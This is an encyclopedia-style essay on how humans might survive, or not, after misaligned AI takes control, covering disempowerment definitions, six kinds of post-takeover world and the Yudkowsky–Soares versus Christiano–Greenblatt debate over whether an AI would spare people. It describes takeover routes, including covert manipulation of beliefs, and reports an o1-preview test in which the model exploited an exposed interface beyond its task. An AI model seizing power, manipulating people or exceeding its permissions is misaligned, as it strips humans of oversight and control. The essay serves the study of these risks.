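# Human survival without control after AI misalignment

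## What it means to survive without control

Humans survive without control if they live through the arrival of misaligned artificial intelligence but no longer decide where civilisation goes. In some possible futures, scattered groups live among the ruins of a war they lost. In others, billions of people are healthier and richer than anyone today, but AI systems run the economy, the armies and the laboratories, and no election can change that. Researchers call these outcomes disempowerment, loss of control or AI takeover. The terms overlap but are not synonyms, and some of the apparent disagreement about the subject arises because people use one word for different futures.

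### Misalignment, takeover and existential catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned when its aims differ seriously from what its developers or users intended. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and they cannot tell exactly what the trained system will pursue in situations they never tried. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that such a system could do great damage without being conscious or hostile to people.

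An AI system with an odd aim becomes dangerous when it has power. Money, computing hardware and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so a capable system that pursues a large goal has some reason to seek them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives it as one of the main reasons for taking AI power-seeking seriously. The thesis is about incentives, and whether a particular system acts on them depends on how it was built and who is watching it.

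AI takeover means that misaligned AI seizes effectively all power, by force or by stealth. The term excludes an AI that gained its influence through bargains and then honoured them. Most takeover stories feature superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. People could also lose their influence without any seizure, if firms, governments and households gradually replaced them with AI until human decisions hardly mattered. This is usually called gradual disempowerment.

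An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it. Extinction is the plainest case, but the definition has also included survival with permanently and drastically reduced potential since the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into academic use in 2002. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* names three ways this can happen without extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably bad. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape, then loses everything that made the prospect good. A technologically advanced world in which AI holds the power and people live at the margin looks most like flawed realisation. If an AI prevents survivors from rebuilding, their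 situation looks more like stagnation, at least from their own perspective.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies the same outcomes by what becomes locked in. Humans may go extinct, civilisation may collapse unrecoverably, or there may be "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form", which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives examples. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but that persists because people cannot coordinate a way out. The entry borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone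 who refuses. A desired dystopia pleases most of its inhabitants but lacks most of what makes a future worth having.

Enforced, undesired and desired dystopias all have counterparts under AI. An AI that confined people against their will would create an enforced dystopia. Competition could lead to an undesired one by pushing every company and state to hand decisions to machines, even though none of them wanted to. People who had come to like an arrangement that an AI designed for its own ends would be living in a desired dystopia, and asking them would not reveal that anything was wrong.

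### Between a good future and extinction

In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simpler scale of eutopia (a good future for humanity), disempowerment and extinction. For Nesov, eutopia requires more than material comfort. Biological humans must have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings themselves, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A world does not qualify if AIs let some former humans grow but only into ornamental roles, if people still die unwillingly of old age or disease, or if AIs bar people from running their minds on faster, non-biological hardware. The growth has to be voluntary and self-directed, and those who prefer to remain ordinary humans should keep a reasonable share of resources.

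Because the top level is set so high, disempowerment covers everything from misery to luxury. Nesov thinks the word "doom" is harmful here. People who talk about the probability of doom may mean extinction, or they may mean disempowerment and everything worse, and they often don't say by what date. Many people also feel that they have little power now and are doing fine, so disempowerment seems to them close to a good outcome. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast and still give very different probabilities of doom.

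Nesov sees people on both sides exploiting the ambiguity. Someone who fears extinction may speak of "existential risk", a wider category that is easier to defend, and so lose listeners who do not regard disempowerment as a disaster. Someone who welcomes superintelligence as humanity's successor may advertise abundance and stability, and treat the gap between disempowerment and eutopia as a detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, frames his case around extinction. Nesov thinks most of that case would still hold if some AIs cared about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form. An objection that only shows why an AI might leave people alive therefore does not weaken the argument that humanity would be disempowered. That seems logically right, although it matters only to readers who think disempowerment is itself a serious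 loss.

Academic usage is also inconsistent. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, while Nesov treats the two as separate outcomes. Separating them is more useful when discussing survivors, and disempowerment then has a fairly exact meaning: people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, whether or not they live well.

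What makes it permanent is a further matter, and Sienicki and Sienicki are the most careful about it. They recognise three endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains; a disaster that killed billions would fall short of it. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has lost for good the capacity it needs to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, even if people are still alive. Permanent human disempowerment, their remaining endpoint, is compatible with large and prosperous populations. It has two conditions, and both must hold:

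- Humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course.
- Realistic means of restoring that influence are permanently gone.

People lose control of AI when they permanently lose the ability to revise what they have delegated, whether by changing the rules, sacking the agent or switching supplier. Heavy reliance on AI is not enough, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping these powers, and neither is a temporary interruption of control. Anyone who claims that control has been lost in this sense should explain why nothing could restore it.

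Sienicki and Sienicki's notation helps separate how much agency people have now from their prospects of keeping or regaining it, which are easy to confuse. *H* is how much effective agency people have at a given moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). *Q* is the probability that meaningful human agency is preserved or restored given *F*, some hazardous process involving AI. The probability of permanent disempowerment given *F* is then 1 − *Q*. An occupied country, for example, can have an *H* close to zero but good prospects of liberation. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for *H* or *Q*, so the notation clarifies the distinction but doesn't measure either quantity.

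The same goes for a piece of bookkeeping that has more practical bite. Write *E* for any of the three endpoints and *C* for a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with AI's involvement. The total probability of an existential outcome is

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

The last term covers futures in which people permanently lose their influence without a disaster. Anyone who estimates existential risk by imagining catastrophes and asking which ones humanity would recover from implicitly sets that term to zero.

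### Which kinds of power people would lose

Bales analyzes disempowerment by distinguishing two senses of "power." One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do. A person has power to do things to the extent that they can carry out a broad range of actions. Someone who discovers a cure for cancer gains more power to do things, and so do patients.

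Bales derives three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but we wouldn't say the coach disempowers them, because they consent to it and benefit from it. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life: to get food and shelter, form friendships, and do something meaningful. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a species, when people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Rule by a human dictator doesn't count as disenfranchisement in this sense, because AI would not be making the decisions.

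Incapacitation, domination and having no say can occur separately, so survival without control can take many forms. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galactic civilisation. People on Earth could run their own affairs and live well. They would not be incapacitated, and perhaps not actively dominated, but they would have no say in nearly everything that civilisation did. Bales allows that some would refuse to call this disempowerment, and he suspects that the choice of word depends on whether one thinks the outcome is bad.

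Bales shows that a quick argument that AI power must mean human weakness relies on two different senses of power. The argument is that one party gains power at another's expense and AI will gain power, so people will lose it. Power over someone does come at that person's expense, but the reason for expecting AI to seek power concerns the power to achieve things, which one party can gain without taking it from another. The argument therefore needs a connection between the two senses, and Bales examines two possible ones.

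An AI might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. On one account, seeking such power makes sense only within a middle range of ability called the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not subdue people, and a stronger one that did every job better and had nothing to fear from them would have little reason to try. Even within the zone, force would have to serve the AI better than trade. Nations often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to conquer them, and an AI that attacked people would risk retaliation by people with AI systems of their own.

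The other candidate is that an AI might deprive people of what they need by taking resources or altering the environment, without trying to control them. This depends on how broad the AI's goals are and doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. A system that aims to give advice about one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one that aims to make money, with no limit on how much or by when, could use everything there is. Bales finds that unbounded goals like this make large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement both much more plausible.

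Bales concludes that the most radical disempowerment requires AI systems far more capable than people, with very broad goals and an unlimited pursuit of power. In April 2024, he judged the arguments for expecting such systems to be speculative, and guessed that AI would not seek power insatiably. His conclusion is about active takeover, and weaker AI could still erode human influence in other ways. He deliberately leaves aside the possibilities that a group of humans uses AI to seize power, or that the world grows so complex with AI that people can no longer steer it. He also mentions, without pursuing it, that many AI systems with modest goals might together have the same effect as one with boundless goals.

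### What "loss of control" measures

Governments and AI companies mostly avoid the word "disempowerment" and write about loss of control. The International AI Safety Report uses the term in a stricter sense, for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, observe that the European wording, read literally, would already cover a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing.

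To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to put a price on the outcome. They plotted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from an American national risk assessment.
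- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios landed here.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standing example. The other four scenarios landed here.

Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment off their scale, and a footnote explains that they excluded it because of "its uncertain nature". That is reasonable for a team that wanted scenarios it could estimate in dollars, but their measure would have ranked disempowerment poorly anyway. They use economic impact as a proxy for severity and the same dollar figure as a proxy for persistence. A humanity that lived in comfort under AI rule might lose no output, and would then score close to zero on both. Yet they describe the upper boundary of the scale as the point where humanity loses control over its future in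 an absolute sense, and permanent disempowerment fits that description well. Readers who treat the scale's three degrees as a full list of what can go wrong will miss most of the worlds described below.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that writers in this literature worry about people losing control of AI but seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone might wreck the systems that supply their food or information. One group can also lose control while another keeps it, and a person can lose control over small matters but keep it over large ones. The goal-setting part of the definition matters here because some of the worlds described below leave people able to get what they want but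 interfere with what they want in the first place.

### Six kinds of world

The futures that writers have described differ in how people lost control, how many survive, what they keep, and whether they know they have lost control. The boundaries are loose, and a world could move from one row of the table to another.

| World | How people lost control | How many live | What they keep | Whether they know |
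|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors of a violent takeover | By force | Anything from scattered groups to most of humanity | Whatever the AI neither destroyed nor wanted | Yes |
| Shelters, reserves and digital copies | By force or stealth | A selection, or everyone in stored form | Life under supervision, or a chance of revival | Residents probably do; stored minds do not |
| Comfort on a tiny share of resources | By any route | Possibly everyone, and their descendants | Health, wealth and local freedom | Probably |
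| Human office-holders, AI decisions | By delegation | Nearly everyone, at least at first | Titles, votes and legal ownership | Some do |
| People steered by what they hear | By stealth | Nearly everyone | The feeling of choosing | No |
| Life worse than death | By force, most likely | Any number | Life, with no way out of it | Yes |

Two published sets of scenarios help fill in the rows. The physicist Max Tegmark sketched twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has one ending in which the developers slow down and one in which they race.

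Few scenarios in these collections leave survivors after a violent takeover. In Tegmark's "Conquerors", the AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and kills them by a method they do not understand. Everyone also dies in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The case for survivors comes more from argument than from stories. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human populations are spread out and vary widely in how much they depend on infrastructure, so a process that destroyed every major institution would still need another way to kill the last people. Bales suggests that an AI might disempower people only while they were dangerous, then leave them alone once they no longer posed a threat. He adds that the AI might remove that threat just by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies. Together, these arguments describe a world in which people farm, trade and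 raise children on land the AI has no use for, but the AI destroys any chip factory they start to build. The number of survivors would depend on how many people the AI had to kill to seize power.

In the second row the AI keeps people on purpose. The standard example is Tegmark's "Zookeeper", in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. People might have better conditions than that, living in sealed shelters while industry makes the surface uninhabitable, or in a reserve the size of a continent. They might also get much less space. One commenter on Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) suggests that an AI in a hurry to industrialise might use the fewest resources by digitising everyone, then running the copies or rebuilding the bodies when convenient. To use even less, an AI could skip the scanning and restart humanity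 later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the parts of humans in the first generation's society. The commenter concedes that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity".

Another participant recalls that in *AI 2027* what remains of a person may be storage space for a brain scan. Whether that counts as survival depends on a philosophical dispute that engineering can't settle. Someone in the same discussion, considering the revival of frozen brains, says that a reconstruction with his memories would be something like a twin brother who branched off later than usual, and that he sees no strong reason to want one. On that view, a world of stored scans counts as extinction, while on the opposing view it may hold every human who was alive at the time.

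Nesov himself expects a gentler outcome, and his essay gives the fullest account of life on a tiny share of resources. He supposes that AIs end up caring at least slightly about human welfare. Matter and energy are the only things scarce for a mature superintelligence, so it could manage humanity's share about as well as physics permits, and people could have excellent health, long lives and as much meaningful difficulty as they wanted. They would lose the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Nesov puts the reachable universe at about 4 billion galaxies, of which humanity would get a sliver. Because a given amount of matter can support only so much thinking, nobody living on that sliver could ever grow to match the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, as resources everywhere run down, the small share would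 also mean shorter lives.

People disagree about this world more than about any other, partly because they hold different moral theories. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian could consider even a world where everyone lived like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries a dystopia, because most of the attainable value would never come into being. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive might be delighted with it. Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" is a similar but less free world in which everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve.

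When people hold the offices but AI makes the decisions, society may look the same from outside. Ministers still sign laws and shareholders still own companies. But the AI drafts the laws, runs the companies and writes the briefings ministers rely on, and overruling it would mean giving up so much, or be so obviously foolish, that nobody does. *AI 2027* depicts an early version of this in a fictional AI company, which becomes a corporation of AIs managed by fewer and fewer humans, who are increasingly sidelined. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of short posts and replies on LessWrong, describes a longer sequence in which human labour loses its value and people retire, handing over "all the keys of power" but keeping their titles. The AIs are content to work for them for a time, but then AI values drift and at some point the AIs stop doing what people ask.

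The computer scientist David Duvenaud offers a historical parallel in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, but mostly had no part in a vast new source of wealth that grew up around it. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. The comparison shows how ownership and rank can outlast influence. It is a weaker guide to what happens next, because the people who displaced the kings were human and shared most of the kings' needs.

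In Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario, a nearly all-knowing AI maximises human happiness, intervening only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. A misaligned system could use the same method for any purpose, by choosing which news people see, which experts they come to trust and which causes seem hopeless to them. In a darker version in *Varieties of Doom*, a character suspects that everything she deals with is an AI called CelestAI in disguise, and according to the narration she is probably right. Humans could also lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over the course of a generation, a possibility raised in one contribution published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre that collects expert opinion.

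This row is hard to fit to the definitions. Bales says that AI which influences civilisation indirectly, by shaping human beliefs and preferences, does not disenfranchise people but raises similar issues. Events still depend on people's choices, but the AI influences those choices. Chin and colleagues' definition handles the case better. It divides control into setting goals and reliably achieving them, and people who reliably achieve goals that something else has planted in them have kept only the second. This is also the only row in which the inhabitants, if surveyed, would say that all was well.

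The last kind is a life that the people living it would rather not have. The classic fictional example is Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a war computer exterminates humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torment. Neither Tegmark's list nor *AI 2027* contains anything comparable, except perhaps a zoo with especially bad conditions. Hatred like that of Ellison's computer is also the least likely motive. Nesov observes that the animals people treat worst, those in factory farms, suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something useful from them. He infers that a mature superintelligence, having no use for people, would have no such reason to make them miserable. This inference applies only to AIs that no longer need anything from humans. An AI in Bales's Goldilocks zone, which still depends on human labour and fears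 human resistance, would have a use for people and a motive for harsh measures. An AI whose goals referred directly to people, in some distorted form, might keep them alive in bad conditions long after it stopped needing their work.

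## The case that nobody would be spared

People survive in all six of these worlds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect a misaligned superintelligence to leave nobody alive. They make the case for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a long online supplement. The shortest version is Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which addresses why an AI that was indifferent to people would go to the trouble of killing them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he answered that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

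### How indifference kills

Soares assumes an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people, and which can achieve them more fully with more matter and energy. Such an AI would have a use for the things people live on. Plants and animals store energy, and Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Even that small amount would be useful to the AI if it exceeded the energy used to harvest it. An early gain could also grow, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and a probe that leaves sooner can reach more of them. Yudkowsky gives the same reason in the *Transcript* of a follow-up Q&A with the podcast Bankless, when the hosts ask why an AI wouldn't just fly off somewhere more interesting.

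People often reply that there is far more energy elsewhere, so the AI could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. Soares answers that it could take the asteroids, the biosphere and the Sun, and that taking the Sun alone would kill everyone, because enclosing it in solar collectors would freeze Earth.

In *Welfare Biology and AI*, Drescher (2026) explains why a growing AI civilisation would turn to the Sun for energy instead of building reactors on Earth. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would yield only about as much energy as the Sun puts out in half a day. Heat is a tighter limit, because all the power a reactor produces ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate away. Adding just 1 percent to the solar power Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.7 degrees. An AI that used energy on anything like a stellar scale would overheat Earth unless it did so in space.

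Soares's next reason is the AI's own safety. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and that rival would be a threat even if the people themselves might not be. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever people built next, or monitoring clever people who were trying to avoid it.

This seems to me the weaker of the two reasons once an AI is very powerful.

 

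Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to the post, points out that several superintelligent AI guards per human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive. This is consistent with Bales's suggestion that an AI might only keep people away from a few dangerous technologies. Fear of a rival gives an AI good reason to disempower people by taking away their ability to build computers. It becomes a reason to kill them if the AI is not yet strong enough to guard them reliably, or if killing takes fewer resources than guarding. A strictly indifferent AI would choose killing even if the saving were small.

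### Trade, cows and horses

Perhaps a misaligned AI would spare people because it could gain from trading with them. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and works alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours.

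The sums hold only if the Sylvanians go on existing and keep their land. They compare trade with no trade, and leave out the option of taking over Sylvania and putting its land to better use. Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that a person's work is worth more than the food, space and sunlight needed to keep them alive. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land. Soares extends the argument to people's atoms, saying an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange those atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it didn't have to pay.

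One objection is that people keep cows and haven't killed all the horses. Soares replies that people keep cows because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful, and that cattle numbers may collapse if laboratory-grown meat succeeds. The horse population fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are mostly there because some people like them. Soares accepts that an AI would likewise not kill people if it enjoyed having them around more than anything else it could make from the same material.

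A critic in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *The Sun is big* thinks this argument ignores what an AI would lose by killing people. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but that doesn't mean it would gain by doing so. Killing people would have to gain the AI more than it lost through their resistance, damage to a legal order that other AIs may rely on, and a reputation for preying on the weak. The atoms in a human body, meanwhile, have near-perfect substitutes everywhere. Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone at once, without a fight and with hardly any loss, and that energy gained early would let it reach more star systems later.

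Both sides are now comparing two very small quantities, and the result depends on how far ahead a single AI gets. The drawbacks the critic points to are real if many AIs of similar strength depend on common rules, even when people themselves are helpless, but they mostly disappear if one AI gets far ahead of everyone else.

### Why an AI would not stop at enough

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument needs at least one superintelligence that takes all the sunlight, and that a less ambitious one might settle for a few gigawatts. His simplest reason for expecting one that takes it all is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

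Yudkowsky also thinks that training on hard problems produces persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into software that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and started a new copy of the software with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky compares this persistence to that of the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without having any feelings about them.

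Games also supply counterexamples. Commenters on the LessWrong copy note that the Go program AlphaGo often gives away points near the end of a game it is sure to win, because its designers rewarded it for winning and not for the margin. A superhuman system can therefore do less than it is capable of once its goal is secure. That supports Bales's point that much depends on whether an AI's goals have limits. Yudkowsky answers that an AI produced by today's methods would probably have many goals, and that a single goal without limits would give it a use for more energy. An AI with modest goals might also build a less modest one to do its work. These are plausible guesses about minds that nobody has yet examined, and the argument depends more on them than on the example of horses.

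*On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong essay, attributes the pressure to competition instead. More machines and technology give an advantage over rivals, so agents that can't coordinate have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines. The essay gives 10,000 years as a deliberately conservative deadline for most of this to happen. This could happen even if not every AI is insatiable, since those that hold back would fall behind those that don't.

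### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote the sunlight essay against a claim he attributes to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. On their view, the Solar System is so big that superintelligences will have no use for Earth's share of it. He grants that the share is tiny. Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. The fraction of sunlight it intercepts is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

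π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors orbit separately), leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, whom he credits with $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his fortune. Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

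Commenters objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the needy would have been right. Yudkowsky's narrower point is that whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that keeping forty-one stones in the house would also be a negligible expense, but almost nobody does it.

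Another commenter thinks a better comparison would be asking to keep something one already has. That request sounds more sympathetic, but an indifferent AI would have no sympathy for the people making it.

Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight is also harder than it sounds, because Earth moves. Drescher considers a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. At any moment, the collectors that would block Earth's sunlight lie in a patch covering about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, in line with Yudkowsky's figure. But over a year the patch sweeps out a thin ring around the sphere. The ring is as wide as Earth appears from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, and covers a fraction *R* / *d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

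The two prices belong to different designs. Passive collectors can't steer, so the builder has to keep the whole ring empty. Steerable collectors can move aside when they are about to cast a shadow on Earth, so the loss of light falls back to the $77 level. But each one needs engines and sensors, which add mass and building time.

Even these figures are idealised. Any object that orbits the Sun freely crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit, so passive collectors could stay out of the ring only if something besides gravity, such as sunlight pressure, held them in place. Both prices also treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 1.4 million kilometres wide. At Mercury's distance, the light on its way to Earth fills a patch roughly 850,000 kilometres across. A ring that wide would take up about 0.7 percent of the sphere, equivalent to more than $1 billion of Arnault's money. More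 collectors beyond Earth's orbit could recover most of the light that came through the gap and missed Earth, but they would also have to be built.

Collectors also give off infrared radiation, which Yudkowsky and Soares note would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reports a calculation in which a large sphere of solar panels warms Earth by 140 degrees. A partial swarm at a little over twice Earth's distance from the Sun would warm it by less than 3 degrees, but would harvest only 4 percent of the Sun's energy, so an AI that accepted this compromise would give up far more sunlight than a ring's worth.

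The gap in the swarm would also need upkeep, because collectors fail and drift. Drescher expects an indifferent AI to eventually let the gap close, even if the swarm was designed to spare Earth. She uses a construction schedule from a 2013 study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which the builders take Mercury apart in 31 years. On that schedule, Earth's sunlight would hardly change for the first 27 years, and most of the loss would come in the last two or three. The surface would then freeze within months.

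None of this alters Yudkowsky's conclusion, which depends only on the AI having to give up something to spare humanity. An AI that wouldn't pay $77 for something it has no interest in wouldn't pay $7 million either. The correction matters more to his opponents, who hope that a very faint preference for human survival would be enough. An AI willing to give up a billionth of the Sun's output could accept the light lost in the steerable design, but Drescher's ring would require about 40,000 times that billionth. Both amounts are negligible, though, compared with everything a superintelligence might eventually reach.

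An AI could also keep people alive without preserving Earth's daylight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky uses this figure to argue that the size of the Solar System doesn't matter, because an AI that wanted people alive could sustain them in a much smaller one.

### The premise about caring

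Soares and Yudkowsky have a good argument that if AIs held effectively all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, people would die. Some of their critics accept this. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, calls it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but he agrees that everyone would die if the AIs neither cared about people nor had outside incentives to spare them. Yudkowsky agreed in the Bankless Q&A that an AI would need to care only by "a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity.

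The dispute is about whether an AI would care about humans even that much. Soares acknowledges that his post does not establish that AI would be wholly indifferent to them, which is a key further step towards the conclusion that everyone will probably die. He believes it would be indifferent because he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky add that an AI with a slight fondness for people might prefer to alter them before sparing them.

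They treat other motives for keeping people around in much the same way. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the index to this part of the supplement, lists as one of their central points that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* applies this to curiosity. An AI that valued interesting minds could build more interesting ones out of the same matter. One that valued its own history could preserve human brains, or keep a file recording where the atoms used to be, without keeping anybody alive. They "mostly" expect superintelligence to simply kill people, but can't rule out that it would store records of people or occasionally run copies of them under controlled conditions.

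In the discussion under his 2023 post, Soares had similarly conceded that he could not confidently rule out a modest future for humanity, perhaps on an asteroid converted into a computer, in a zoo kept by aliens or, with luck, with a whole star to itself. The zoo would require aliens to buy stored human minds from the AI. He had not thought much about which outcome was most likely, because to him they all matter little compared with losing the cosmic endowment.

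Shulman objected that most people have the opposite priorities and care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. He argued that anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should therefore have good grounds for that claim in particular. The complaint is fair, since the book has "dies" in its title. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thinks that outcome unlikely. Every way he finds plausible for humanity to continue involves something he would call death, and he doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces people with a version optimised to its own taste. By his standard, people whom an AI killed and later revived from a scan would have died, even if the copies disagreed. The comfortable humans in Nesov's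 scenario, who keep a sliver of the universe, would be alive, but Soares considers that future improbable.

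## The case that a takeover would leave many people alive

Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Vladimir Nesov think that misaligned AI could take control of the future away from people. They think this would be a disaster, but that many people would probably survive it. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, who think everyone would almost certainly die if AI had all the power.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He has since become more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and warns that "most people could die" as a result. This warning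 is consistent with the estimate he gave Soares in 2023, of about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. The change is in how soon he thinks it might happen.

### What sparing people would cost

Yudkowsky's $77 represents the sunlight an AI would give up to keep people alive, but Christiano and Greenblatt think its main loss would be delay. An economy run by AI could grow so fast that its by-products made Earth unlivable before anyone had enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere. Christiano finds this threat more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere. To keep people alive, the AI would have to build more slowly for a while, put its heavy industry in space, or move people somewhere safe. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that this would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

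Ord puts the loss from receding galaxies at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential per year, so a month's delay costs

(1 / 12) × (1 / 5,000,000,000) = 1 / 60,000,000,000

Even a year's delay would lose the AI only a fifth of a billionth of the available resources, so Greenblatt can estimate the loss at well below a billionth without knowing exactly how long the delay would be.

Once the delay is over, looking after people takes almost no resources compared with what the delay loses. In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that even giving humanity a whole star permanently would be negligible next to the delay. Using Nesov's figure of 4 billion reachable galaxies, with about 100 billion stars in each, a month's delay loses nearly 7 billion stars on average, while humanity would live on the light of one. An AI that had kept people safe through its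 first burst of growth would therefore gain very little by getting rid of them afterwards.

How people lived would depend on how much delay the AI would accept. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then let the oceans boil. Keeping Earth habitable would delay it longer. Greenblatt thinks this delay would be under three years and probably under one, which at Ord's rate would lose the AI at most six tenths of a billionth of the universe it could otherwise reach.

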